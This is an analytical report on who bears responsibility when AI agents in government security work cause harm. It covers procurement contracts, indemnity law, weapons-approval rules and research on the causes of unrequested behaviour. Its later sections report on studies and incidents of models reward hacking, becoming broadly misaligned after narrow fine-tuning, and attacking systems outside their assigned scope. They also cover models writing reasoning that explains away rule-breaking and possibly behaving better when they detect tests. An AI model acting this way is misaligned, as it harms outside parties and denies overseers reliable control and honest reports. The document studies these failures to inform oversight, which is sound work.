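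### The "minimal refusal rates" document

A laboratory limits a model through its usage policy and by training the model to refuse some requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) quotes a line from modification P00003 to OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement. OpenAI's deliverables included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which the document defines as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". The government redacted much of the rest, and the visible text does not identify which requests the models should stop refusing.

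Both parties deny that the phrase is in the contract they signed. OpenAI told The Intercept that the document appeared to be an earlier Pentagon draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesperson said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". But The Intercept had asked only for final, executed documents, and none of those it received was labelled a draft. A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded version of P00003, but it doesn't show whether that version included the disputed words.

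The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and said days afterwards that the document was not final. Neither side has released what it says is the correct text. In the agreement of 27 February, the section with the same heading is entirely blacked out.

The public evidence does not show what the parties signed. By OpenAI's own account, however, the Pentagon proposed the wording, so an agency has asked a laboratory for much the same thing as the agency in the worked case wanted. Khlaaf told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant few or no safeguards. The wording may have a more innocent explanation, because an agency with legitimate work in a dangerous field may reasonably want fewer refusals. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control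 and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

The contract term "minimal refusal rates" is poorly drafted, though, whichever reading is right. It sets no number and does not distinguish a needless refusal from one that prevents harm. It also covers only how a model responds to requests. An agent could refuse nothing and still take actions nobody requested, so a contract that calls for fewer refusals needs a separate limit on unrequested actions.

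### Who bears an open-ended loss

A laboratory that fears enormous claims may ask the agency to promise to cover them, but a US agency usually cannot. The Anti-Deficiency Act bars federal officials from committing the government to spend money that Congress has not appropriated, and an unlimited indemnity could do that. For the same reason, procurement rules make software licence clauses unenforceable if they require a government customer to indemnify the vendor.

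Two makers of Agent Orange tried to recover their costs from the government without a written promise of reimbursement. Between 1964 and 1968, the US military bought the herbicide to strip forest cover in Vietnam, and it prescribed the formula and even the markings on the drums. Veterans later sued the manufacturers over illnesses they attributed to the herbicide, and in 1984 the companies settled for $180 million. Hercules paid about $18.8 million and the much smaller Thompson about $3.1 million. The two had also spent more than $9 million on legal costs. When they asked the government to reimburse them, the U.S. Department of Justice replied that the government had never promised that its orders would not lead to lawsuits.

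The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the government, six to two. It held that the Spearin rule protects a contractor when the government's plans prevent it from doing the job, but not against later claims by third parties. Thompson had a stronger argument, because the government had compelled it to produce the herbicide under the Defense Production Act and knew more about the hazards. The Court held that even these facts did not create an implied promise to indemnify. The Anti-Deficiency Act made it unlikely that a contracting officer had made such a promise, and Congress had passed detailed laws for cases where it wanted the government to provide indemnity.

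Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the same Act. If he had used it and the model had then injured someone, Anthropic could not have relied on the government to pay its legal bills. The Court thought the companies' appeal to fairness was weaker because the veterans could not recover from the government either. That is an odd reason, since it meant the government, which had chosen the formula, contributed nothing to the settlement.

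A company that wants the government to cover its losses must get that promise in writing, under a statute that allows it. The broadest such statute, Public Law 85-804 of 1958, lets the Pentagon and certain other agencies indemnify contractors against risks that the contract defines as unusually hazardous or nuclear. The indemnity covers losses that insurance does not, except those caused by wilful misconduct or bad faith among the contractor's senior managers. A narrower law, 10 U.S.C. 3861, permits similar promises in research and development contracts with the Army, Navy and Air Force, so it would not help a laboratory under contract to an intelligence agency outside those departments.

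Both laws require the parties to define the danger in advance, which is difficult for behaviour that nobody foresaw, but the definition need not predict each act. For example, "actions by the agent on machines outside its assigned list" would cover many unforeseen acts, and the parties in the worked case had good reason to think of such a definition after the two stray test runs.

The SAFETY Act of 2002 caps the liability of companies that sell anti-terrorism technology approved by the Department of Homeland Security, usually at the level of insurance the department requires. The cap applies only to claims arising from an act of terrorism, so it would not cover damage that an agent causes on its own, as in the worked case.

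Some writers on AI liability have proposed the Price-Anderson Act as a better model. Congress passed it in 1957, when companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants because a single accident could bankrupt them. Under the Act, the Department of Energy must indemnify its contractors for nuclear accidents, up to a ceiling of more than $10 billion. The indemnity also covers subcontractors and others who may be liable. The Act is attractive because it makes money available to injured members of the public, whereas an ordinary indemnity may protect only the contractor. In exchange, the department can fine its contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules, although the law treats non-profit contractors more leniently.

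This bargain would be hard to copy for AI. Nuclear contractors work at known sites with known materials, under detailed safety rules. But an AI agent can cause harm on any network it can reach, and experts do not agree on what counts as safe enough. Without detailed safety rules, an indemnity would remove a laboratory's financial reason to be careful and put nothing in its place. A fund for victims could still make sense if agencies used it only for systems that they had strictly limited and could inspect. Otherwise, taxpayers would be insuring decisions that neither they nor, in many cases, Congress could examine.

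### The agency's own loss in the worked case

The hypothetical agency would probably recover little for its exposed records. The agent apparently met the contract's only requirement, the detection rate, and the laboratory had not promised that the agent would stay on its assigned machines. The agency also could not easily rely on the exception for hidden defects after acceptance, because it went ahead after the laboratory told it about the stray runs.

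The agency's best claim would be under a warranty of fitness, if the contract contained one. An agent that hunts intruders and then leaves the agency's records where outsiders can read them is arguably unfit for protecting a network. The laboratory would answer that the agency had asked for fewer refusals and had let the integrator give the agent administrator credentials. It might also argue, citing Spearin's case, that it had merely followed the customer's design. That argument is weaker, since the agency asked for a result and left the laboratory to decide how to retrain the model.

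Even if the agency won its claim on fitness, the limit on damages could restrict what it recovered. The exposure of the records is a consequential loss, and under typical commercial terms the agency would get a corrected agent or a partial refund. If the laboratory had obtained a Public Law 85-804 indemnity for this risk, the agency could be even worse off, because the standard clause also covers damage to government property. A claim against the integrator would depend on who had chosen the credentials, and would be hard to win if the agency's own security staff had approved them.

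A better contract would have made it a condition of acceptance that the agent never act on a machine outside its list. Two breaches in 500 test runs would then have entitled the agency to reject the agent before it ran on a live network. The contract could also have required the laboratory to explain those breaches, to report later incidents (as a Senate bill would require of large suppliers) and to pay for leaks up to a fixed sum. The laboratory might have asked a higher price for these promises or refused to make them. Either response would have helped the agency judge how far the laboratory trusted its own model.

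## Testing and approval before use

A better contract would have let the hypothetical agency reject its AI agent, but someone in the agency would still have had to decide whether to reject it. Approval procedures exist to make a named official responsible for that decision. The official reviews the evidence about a system and signs an approval before it enters service. If the system later does harm, the official has to explain what they knew and why they approved it.

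### What an official signs for

Testing starts with requirements, because testers need something to measure the system against. In the vendor-driven purchases that GAO described, testers can check little more than whether the product does what its maker advertised.

In *developmental testing*, engineers check the system against the requirements and fix what fails. The supplier often does much of this work. In *operational testing*, people like the system's intended users try it in conditions close to real service, ideally supervised by testers who do not work for the project's managers. Lawyers separately review whether the intended use is legal, including under the law of war if the system is a weapon.

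Testing never removes every danger, so an official must formally accept what remains. The US military grades the safety hazards in its equipment and requires a more senior official to accept the more serious ones. A programme manager can accept a medium risk, but only the head of acquisition for the service concerned can accept a high one. The equivalent for a computer system is an *authorisation to operate*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards body, defines this as a decision in which one official explicitly accepts risk to the agency, other organisations, the nation and individuals, who may never have heard of the system.

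An official's approval covers the system as it was on the day of signing. A new version of the model or a wider set of permissions can make the evidence behind that approval out of date, so staff have to monitor the system in use and send it back for approval when it changes. If the approval file recorded a hazard that later causes a failure, the official who signed it cannot call that hazard unforeseeable. Without such a record, blame tends to fall on whoever was operating the system.

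### Directive 3000.09

The best-known American approval rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days, or by 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline.

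Under the 2023 version, an *autonomous* weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A *semi-autonomous* one engages only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must go through legal review and realistic testing, "including analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". Later changes to the software require more testing.

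Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the research chief for the first decision and the acquisition chief for the second. Before fielding, they must verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, and that somebody will monitor it for changes that could cause a failure. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

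| System | Does the directive cover it? | Does it need senior approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Armed drone that selects and attacks its own targets | Yes | Yes |
| Homing missile fired at a target that an operator chose | Yes | No |
| Supervised system that defends a staffed base against incoming missiles | Yes | No |
| Unarmed surveillance drone | No | No |
| Agent that attacks or defends computer networks | No | No |

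The directive is less restrictive than its reputation suggests. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told reporters that it does not prohibit any particular weapon and does not cover early laboratory research, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The directive requires weapon designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that nobody has clarified what level is appropriate or who decides.

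NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The doctrine envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" in place of systems in which a human initiates them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both kinds of system could arguably meet a standard of "appropriate" judgment.

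It is also debatable which weapons need senior approval. Officials must document any decision that a weapon is exempt, but the Pentagon's specialist working group advises on it only when a service or agency asks. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon has left a critical gap. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, even though it fires nothing.

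The exclusions are more important for intelligence agencies. The directive's rule on emergent behaviour is just what the agent in the worked case needed, but the directive does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" or to systems that are not weapons. Those exclusions would cover an AI agent that hunts intruders for the NSA, even though the NSA is part of the Pentagon. The directive would not apply to a CIA AI agent either, because the CIA is outside the Pentagon.

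### Rules for everything else

Systems outside the directive still need a security authorisation before they can run on a government network. That process developed mainly to keep intruders out of ordinary software. It can reveal that an agent's credentials are too broad, but may not show how the agent will use them.

President Trump's June memorandum covers intelligence agencies as well as the military and may fill part of the gap. It requires testing of the AI systems they adopt and gave the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon, acting through the NSA's director, 120 days to submit standard test methods. It also replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security and the guidance issued under it. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the Biden framework sent advanced models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing, while the new approach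 moves testing in-house and makes assurance a term of the contract. As a result, the agencies that want a model will have more say over whether it passes.

The memorandum defines a *reliable* system as one that performs "as required", so an agent could count as reliable by meeting a contract that requires only a detection rate. Its accountability policy states that commanders and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable", but that sentence refers to their obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, and does not mention damage that an agent causes to someone else's network.

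The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable or materially modify a system that missions depend on. This protects operations if a supplier changes its mind. It also means that a laboratory that discovers a fault after delivery may be unable to stop or repair the system on its own, which leaves more of the monitoring to the agency.

Other departments are loosening their own controls. Homeland Security's AI policy covers its intelligence offices. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the department's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement in the policy, including its bans on certain uses, as long as the waiver complies with the law and governmentwide policy. The officer must document the reasons. Such a waiver weakens protection but can strengthen accountability, because it identifies who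 decided that a rule should not apply.

The Pentagon has been stricter about the use of AI to write software. Under guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026, developers remain fully accountable for code that AI writes, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that teams must also record which models and versions they used. These rules would also be sensible for an AI agent's actions, but the guidance only covers software development.

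### The British approach

The UK's rules apply by organisation rather than by weapon. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, is an internal directive that covers robotic and digital systems across the armed forces and the ministry. It would therefore cover a network-defence agent, which is an advantage over Directive 3000.09.

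JSP 936 requires AI projects to follow national and international law and five principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)* adds that requirements cover the whole life of a system. Staff who work with AI must be suitably qualified and experienced, according to AI Knowledge Tree's *Principles into Practice*, a teaching resource on military ethics. UK Defence Journal reports that each major organisation in the Ministry of Defence has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance.

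Naming a responsible officer in advance makes it easier to know whom to question after a failure. But one person who oversees every AI project in a large organisation may know little about each system, so someone who has read the test results still needs to sign the approval. Outsiders also have trouble judging how well the reviews work. The second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, was not publicly available, according to AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*.

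The British rule, JSP 936, also has a gap. It would not have applied if GCHQ, the UK's counterpart to the NSA, had commissioned the agent in the worked case, because GCHQ answers to the Foreign Secretary and is not part of the Ministry of Defence.

### Ten projects out of more than 300

GAO published a review on 14 October 2026 of how Pentagon projects apply the department's own principles for responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a story by the US broadcaster NPR, reports that the auditors surveyed 10 officials, each involved in a different one of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Those projects included tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions.

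Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the six responsible-AI tenets in a 2021 Pentagon memo. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, although the tenets encourage it. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the memo is not a formal instruction.

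The six reports of risk may be a good sign, since a team that identifies a risk can do something about it, but it would help to know why the other four reported none. The answers about requirements are more worrying, because testers who check a system against its requirements will not look for a safeguard missing from them. Not knowing about monitoring may be excusable early in a project, and Czyz said that some of the ten were at an early stage, but an official about to approve a system for use should know.

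These figures cannot show how common the problems are. Even if GAO had picked its ten projects at random, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The officials were also describing their own projects, so they had some reason to be generous.

GAO's finding about staffing does not depend on the sample. The Pentagon authorised 10 posts for its Responsible AI Division in 2023 and had filled three by February 2026. GAO reported that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. Officials told GAO that more access to expertise would help them follow the tenets, so the shortage probably affects the quality of reviews. GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the understaffing and define more clearly the responsibilities of the office that oversees this work. The Pentagon agreed but had not made the changes by 22 October, eight days after publication.

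### Accepting "imperfect alignment"

Hegseth also accepted risk in his January 2026 AI strategy, which states that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". An official who approves a weapon usually accepts specific hazards after seeing evidence about them, but Hegseth accepted a whole category of hazard in advance, without reference to any particular system, on behalf of everyone the department's AI might affect.

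He may have used "alignment" to mean agreement within the bureaucracy as well as in its technical sense, since he repeated the phrase in a speech that month while complaining about slow staffing and committee cycles. The effect of his instructions on testing is clearer. The Department of War memo requires officials to eliminate "blockers" in areas including authorisations to operate and test and evaluation, and to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any non-statutory requirement, which appears to include parts of Directive 3000.09, since the directive is department policy.

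The strategy also calls for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release. This may be reasonable for routine office work, but a new model in a weapon could substantially change the system that officials approved. The directive would then require new tests and possibly a new senior review, and 30 days leaves little time for either.

Inkstick, a foreign-policy magazine, criticises the strategy for measuring success by speed of adoption rather than reliability. This is slightly unfair, since Hegseth also ordered measures of "mission impact". But he made speed of deployment a focus of the monthly reports on the department's leading AI projects, and he set no comparable measure for incidents or near misses. This gives managers a reason to cut testing short.

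The best defence of the strategy is that delays in approval also lead to deaths. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports on a memo intended to reform the Pentagon's historically lengthy approval process for counter-drone weapons. Troops who wait years for such a weapon remain exposed to attack, and an inquiry is unlikely to blame the official who ordered more tests. In approval systems, officials tend to count the harm from action more carefully than the harm from waiting.

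Still, this defence requires someone to estimate, for each system, how many people the delay would endanger and how many the untested system would. Hegseth gave no such estimates and could not have given them for every project at once. As a member of an elected government, he has the authority to accept military risks on behalf of the armed forces, but he has a much weaker claim to accept them on behalf of an unconnected company or people in an allied country. His statement makes him answerable for the pressure on his officials to move fast, but it should not excuse an official who ignored a known fault in a particular system.

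### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that can operate largely automatically. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, a computer classifies them, and the launchers fire interceptors at those it identifies as threats. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. On 23 March a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. A US F-16 pilot then fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

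A British board of inquiry found several causes for the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot computer had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that category were very broad and covered missiles from all over the world, though they could have been based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification equipment did not respond to the battery's electronic challenge, probably because of a power fault. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew lacked complete information about nearby air traffic.

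The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They were fully trained, but their training had focused on generic threats, not on recognising false alarms, and had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance in the war. It found that the system's largely automatic operation was designed for heavy missile attacks and was poorly suited to the conditions in Iraq. Patriot had faced nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 allied flights. It engaged all nine, and none caused any damage. Patriot succeeded on the measure its designers cared most about, much like an agent that meets its detection rate. The board also found that the equipment for identifying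 friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, and that this was unsurprising because training exercises had shown the same problem.

Neither body was responsible for punishing anyone, and there is no public record of a court martial or criminal charge over the three deaths. The inquiries explained the shootings fairly well, but their published findings do not name an official who had accepted the risk of the known identification problem, or hold anyone responsible for sending the batteries to war with it.

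Directive 3000.09 might not have changed this, because a supervised Patriot battery that defends a base against missiles is in a category that does not need senior approval. The directive would still have required realistic testing, which for Iraq should have meant testing with many friendly aircraft in the air.

The danger of delay can justify using an imperfect system, but it does not justify omitting precautions that are available in time. Keeping Patriot out of the war until engineers had perfected it could have led to deaths, because the Iraqi missile threat was real. But narrower classification criteria and training in false alarms would not have required a new weapon, and the communications equipment already existed.

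### The laboratory's warning in the worked case

The laboratory's 500 runs were developmental tests, and they served their purpose by revealing a hazard. Two of the runs produced strays, a rate of about four in every 1,000, so the approving official should have expected strays. Two events are too few to establish the rate precisely, and the true figure could plausibly be as low as one run in 2,000 or as high as one in 70.

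After the warning, the agency could have set a requirement, such as that the agent must stray in fewer than one run in 1,000. To be 95% confident of that, testers would need about 3,000 runs in which it never strayed. That many trials would be prohibitively expensive with missiles, but most software trials can be run automatically. The delay may be only a few days or weeks, so the argument that it would lead to deaths is weak. But the tests would have to resemble real use closely, because a model that can detect testing may behave better during it.

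The agent should have undergone operational testing on a copy of the agency's network, with the same administrator credentials the integrator planned to use. That might have shown what the agent could do with so much access if it strayed from its task. Lawyers should have considered whether it could lawfully access machines that did not belong to the agency. The approving official could then have required narrower credentials, a block on copying records to outside servers, and a rule that stopped the agent if it took any action outside its assigned list.

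Nothing in the facts shows that the agency took any of these steps. An official who signed with the warning in the file should answer for going ahead without precautions. If project staff kept the warning from the official, they should answer for that. A superior who waived the tests to save time should answer for the waiver, whatever the general policy on speed. If nobody signed, the head of the agency is responsible, because it was their job to make sure somebody did.

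## Why unrequested behaviour is hard to trace to a cause

The official who approved the agent in the worked case knew that it had strayed in two of 500 test runs but did not know why, and the laboratory may not have known either. Once the agent has done real harm, the cause matters because each possible cause makes a different party responsible. If the agent strayed because of its training, the laboratory made the decisive choice, but if the cause was its administrator credentials, the integrator or the agency did. Several choices may also have combined to cause the behaviour, and perhaps nobody kept the evidence needed to separate their effects.

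### The chain of choices

After base training, the laboratory usually applies *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and a computer adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many other people also affect what the finished agent does. The table lists their choices and the record each choice usually leaves.

| Choice | Who controls it | Effect on the agent | Record |
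|---|---|---|---|
| Base training | The laboratory | General abilities and habits | Data and training logs, which the laboratory keeps private |
| Reinforcement learning | The laboratory | More of whatever earned high scores | Tasks, scoring rules and samples of the model's attempts |
| Fine-tuning for the agency | The agency requests it and the laboratory does it | Narrower changes, such as fewer refusals | The request, the training examples and any tests before and after |
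| Instructions | The agency and the integrator, sometimes with text from the laboratory | The goal and the stated limits | The text, if somebody saves every version |
| Tools and credentials | The integrator, with the agency's approval | What a bad step can reach | Configuration files and access records |
| Operation | The agency's staff | Which tasks start, and whether anyone steps in | Activity logs on the agency's network |
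| Other agents | Whoever runs them, perhaps another contractor | Messages that the agent may act on | Message logs, possibly in several organisations |
| Attack | An outsider or a disloyal insider | Corrupted data or planted instructions | Perhaps nothing, or false traces |

No party is likely to see all of these records, because the laboratory holds the ones from training and the agency holds the ones from its own network. A fault can also result from the combination of two choices that were each reasonable. For example, a laboratory might test an agent with narrow permissions, and an integrator might take the good results as evidence that the agent is safe with broad ones.

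An attacker can interfere long before the agency receives the model. In October 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on data poisoning, the planting of harmful examples in training data. According to AISI's summary, the work suggests that such attacks may be easier than people had believed. The worked case assumes that nobody tampered with the agent, but real investigators would have to rule that out, and they might need training data that the agency has no right to inspect.

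### Shortcuts that earn a reward

Reinforcement learning can teach a model a method that nobody wanted, because the scoring program often checks only the result. Suppose the laboratory gives its network-defence agent a point for each planted intruder it finds. In one training run, the agent finds an intruder by reading the logs of a machine outside its assigned list. The program awards the point, and training makes the agent more likely to search unassigned machines again. Engineers use the term *reward hacking* for earning a high score by unintended means.

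The greater worry is that a model trained on such shortcuts will behave badly in other settings too. Anthropic tested this in September 2026 while assessing incidents in which its models had got into outsiders' systems. It built a simplified simulation in which the only way to complete a task was to break into another company's platform. Eight of its production models never broke in, but a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to be more willing to exploit flawed scoring did so in 38% of runs.

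This is fairly good evidence that reward hacking can spread, because ordinary Opus 4.8 was among the eight models that never attacked. It does not show that reward hacking caused any particular real incident. The researchers deliberately made the break-in easy, and no laboratory would knowingly release a model with that training.

Anthropic also searched its training for the source of what it calls biased reasoning, but found no single root cause. In biased reasoning, a model's written reasoning explains away evidence that it should stop. In Claude Mythos 5, which produced the worst example, automated graders found mild versions in 1.7% to 3.4% of reinforcement-learning attempts, depending on the stage of training. In the flagged attempts, the model most often argued that the tests would not detect a broken rule. If training had consistently rewarded biased reasoning, it should have become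 more frequent, but it did not.

Anthropic did identify one choice that it thinks contributed to the behaviour. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on some tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and it earned a reward on them only for accepting failure. The other was trained without these tasks and penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers removing the tasks a mistake.

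A later comparison supports that view. Anthropic trained another version from the same half-trained model, using a broader set of such tasks. It averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, against 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Only a laboratory can run such a comparison, because it requires the half-trained model, the training tasks and a great deal of computing power. Anthropic had all of these and still could not fully explain the behaviour, so an agency that has only the finished model should expect to learn less.

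### What narrow fine-tuning can change

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can change its conduct in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues reported the best-known example in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and did not warn the user. Then they asked it open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers, such as claims that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

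The researchers also fine-tuned a version on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate reason, such as a computer-security class. This version showed almost none of the wider misconduct. The insecure code alone therefore does not explain the result, and its apparent purpose seems to have mattered as well.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) recounts that Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident, and that Turner and colleagues (2025) later produced it with training data other than code. Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that broad misconduct is easier to induce than misconduct confined to the training task. If so, an agency that orders a narrow change cannot assume that only the targeted behaviour will change.

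Researchers disagree about why this happens. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model picks up a "malicious persona" from the insecure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead attributes the effect to fine-tuning that erodes the internal structures behind a model's earlier safety training. These explanations could require different precautions. Removing malicious examples might prevent a persona from forming, but if fine-tuning erodes safety training, the laboratory may also need to repeat some of it afterwards. The cause is disputed even though the researchers chose the data and could repeat the experiment freely, which investigators of a real failure can seldom do.

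The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the usual method, described in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), an AI judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Different cut-offs would give a different rate. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues point out that rates also depend on the choice of judge and on a small set of questions, and that the tests can mistake a loss of ability for misalignment. They measured eight kinds of misconduct separately, using eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways, so an agency could not tell from a single score which kind of misconduct to guard against.

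*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it brittle. A few well-behaved examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the training responses differed in length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could push models into misalignment and back repeatedly. If something as minor as response length can change the result, investigators need the exact examples the laboratory used, and would learn very little from a contract that mentions only "fewer refusals".

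### Did the request for fewer refusals matter?

The insecure-code experiments do not show that the agency's request caused its agent to misbehave. Betley and colleagues trained a model to give users insecure code without telling them. In another version, users asked for insecure code for a security class, and the model trained on those examples stayed largely well behaved. Training a model to help authorised staff probe their own network is closer to this second version.

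The effect would depend largely on how the laboratory reduced the refusals. It might use examples in which the model helps with authorised work but still declines to touch machines outside the assignment. Or it might reward the model for complying with every request, which could make it less likely to observe limits in general. The experiments do not establish whether either method would change how an agent behaves after it has accepted a task.

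Mythos 5 is a closer comparison in one respect, because Anthropic preferred a more convenient version and later concluded that the change had probably worsened other behaviour. But that change did not target refusals, and no government had ordered it. The comparison gives the agency in the worked case a reason to test for side effects, but it does not prove that there were any.

Testers could compare the original and adapted models on identical tasks, including some far from the agency's planned use. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that repeatedly tuning a military system for one narrow setting can worsen its performance elsewhere, even in settings that its original training covered, if nobody retests it there. A model that performs perfectly on a copy of the agency's network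 may therefore have changed in ways that matter on other networks.

### Logs and replays

Many agents produce written reasoning before each action, and investigators can read it alongside the log of what the agent did. This reasoning may not support strong claims about why the agent acted, even when it reads like a confession or an excuse. In July, Anthropic relied on such reasoning to suggest that its models had attacked real targets because the models thought the targets were part of a simulation. In September, the company said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

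Its researchers had shown the results of Mythos 5's actions during one incident, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results likely to come from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning had clearly identified the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The Indian Express's *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI, in a separate inquiry, found "significant inconsistency" between the model's actions and its justifications for them. An agent's written reasons are weak evidence of why it acted, even when a complete log provides good evidence of what it did.

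Investigators learn more from replays, in which they restart the model from a saved point in the log, change one thing and see whether it acts differently. They have to do this many times because chance can lead a model to act differently from the same starting point. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began an attack in 83% of replays from one saved point, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. Since the situation was similar for each model, something about Mythos 5 must have contributed.

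Replays can also test the effect of an instruction. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the machines named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, in 40% when it came three turns earlier, and in none without a reminder. In the worked case, a list of assigned machines at the start of a long task might therefore have had little effect by the time the agent strayed. An investigator who only confirmed that the list was there would miss this.

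A replay is an imperfect copy of the original event. Anthropic used a model to simulate the responses of other systems, and it began the replays after Mythos 5 had already begun a harmful course of action, so some of the later misconduct may have continued what was already in the log. An agency may face a greater practical obstacle, because it has the log and the laboratory has the model. One must give the other access before anyone can run a replay.

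### Measuring a tendency

AISI has also measured how often models take harmful actions that nobody requested. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the institute's September results on supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker compromises software that other people then install. In a simulation, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and zero for GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such activity.

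These percentages measure a tendency under particular conditions. The gap between the models suggests that changes to them made a difference, but it does not show which stage of training was responsible. The gap also reflects both inclination and skill, because AISI counted completed attacks, and a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it starts. OpenAI found in its own tests that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both findings could be correct, since a model can break fewer rules in general and still do worse in one kind of test.

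The way AISI ran the simulation also affected the results. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A human operator who refused might have prevented some of those attacks. But the instructions do not fully explain the attacks, because Astra still occasionally completed one after AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope.

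According to AISI, the main limitation is that Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* also acknowledges a broader objection to this kind of research, which is that researchers find the bad behaviour by deliberately searching for it. Misconduct could be much more common in a test designed to provoke it than on an ordinary network.

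Such tests are more useful for comparing conditions than for predicting how often an agent will misbehave in service. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) varied 12 features of the setting and estimated how much each affected unsanctioned behaviour. Investigators could do the same after a real failure by removing the suspected causes and measuring the change in how often the behaviour occurs.

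### Dividing the rise between two changes

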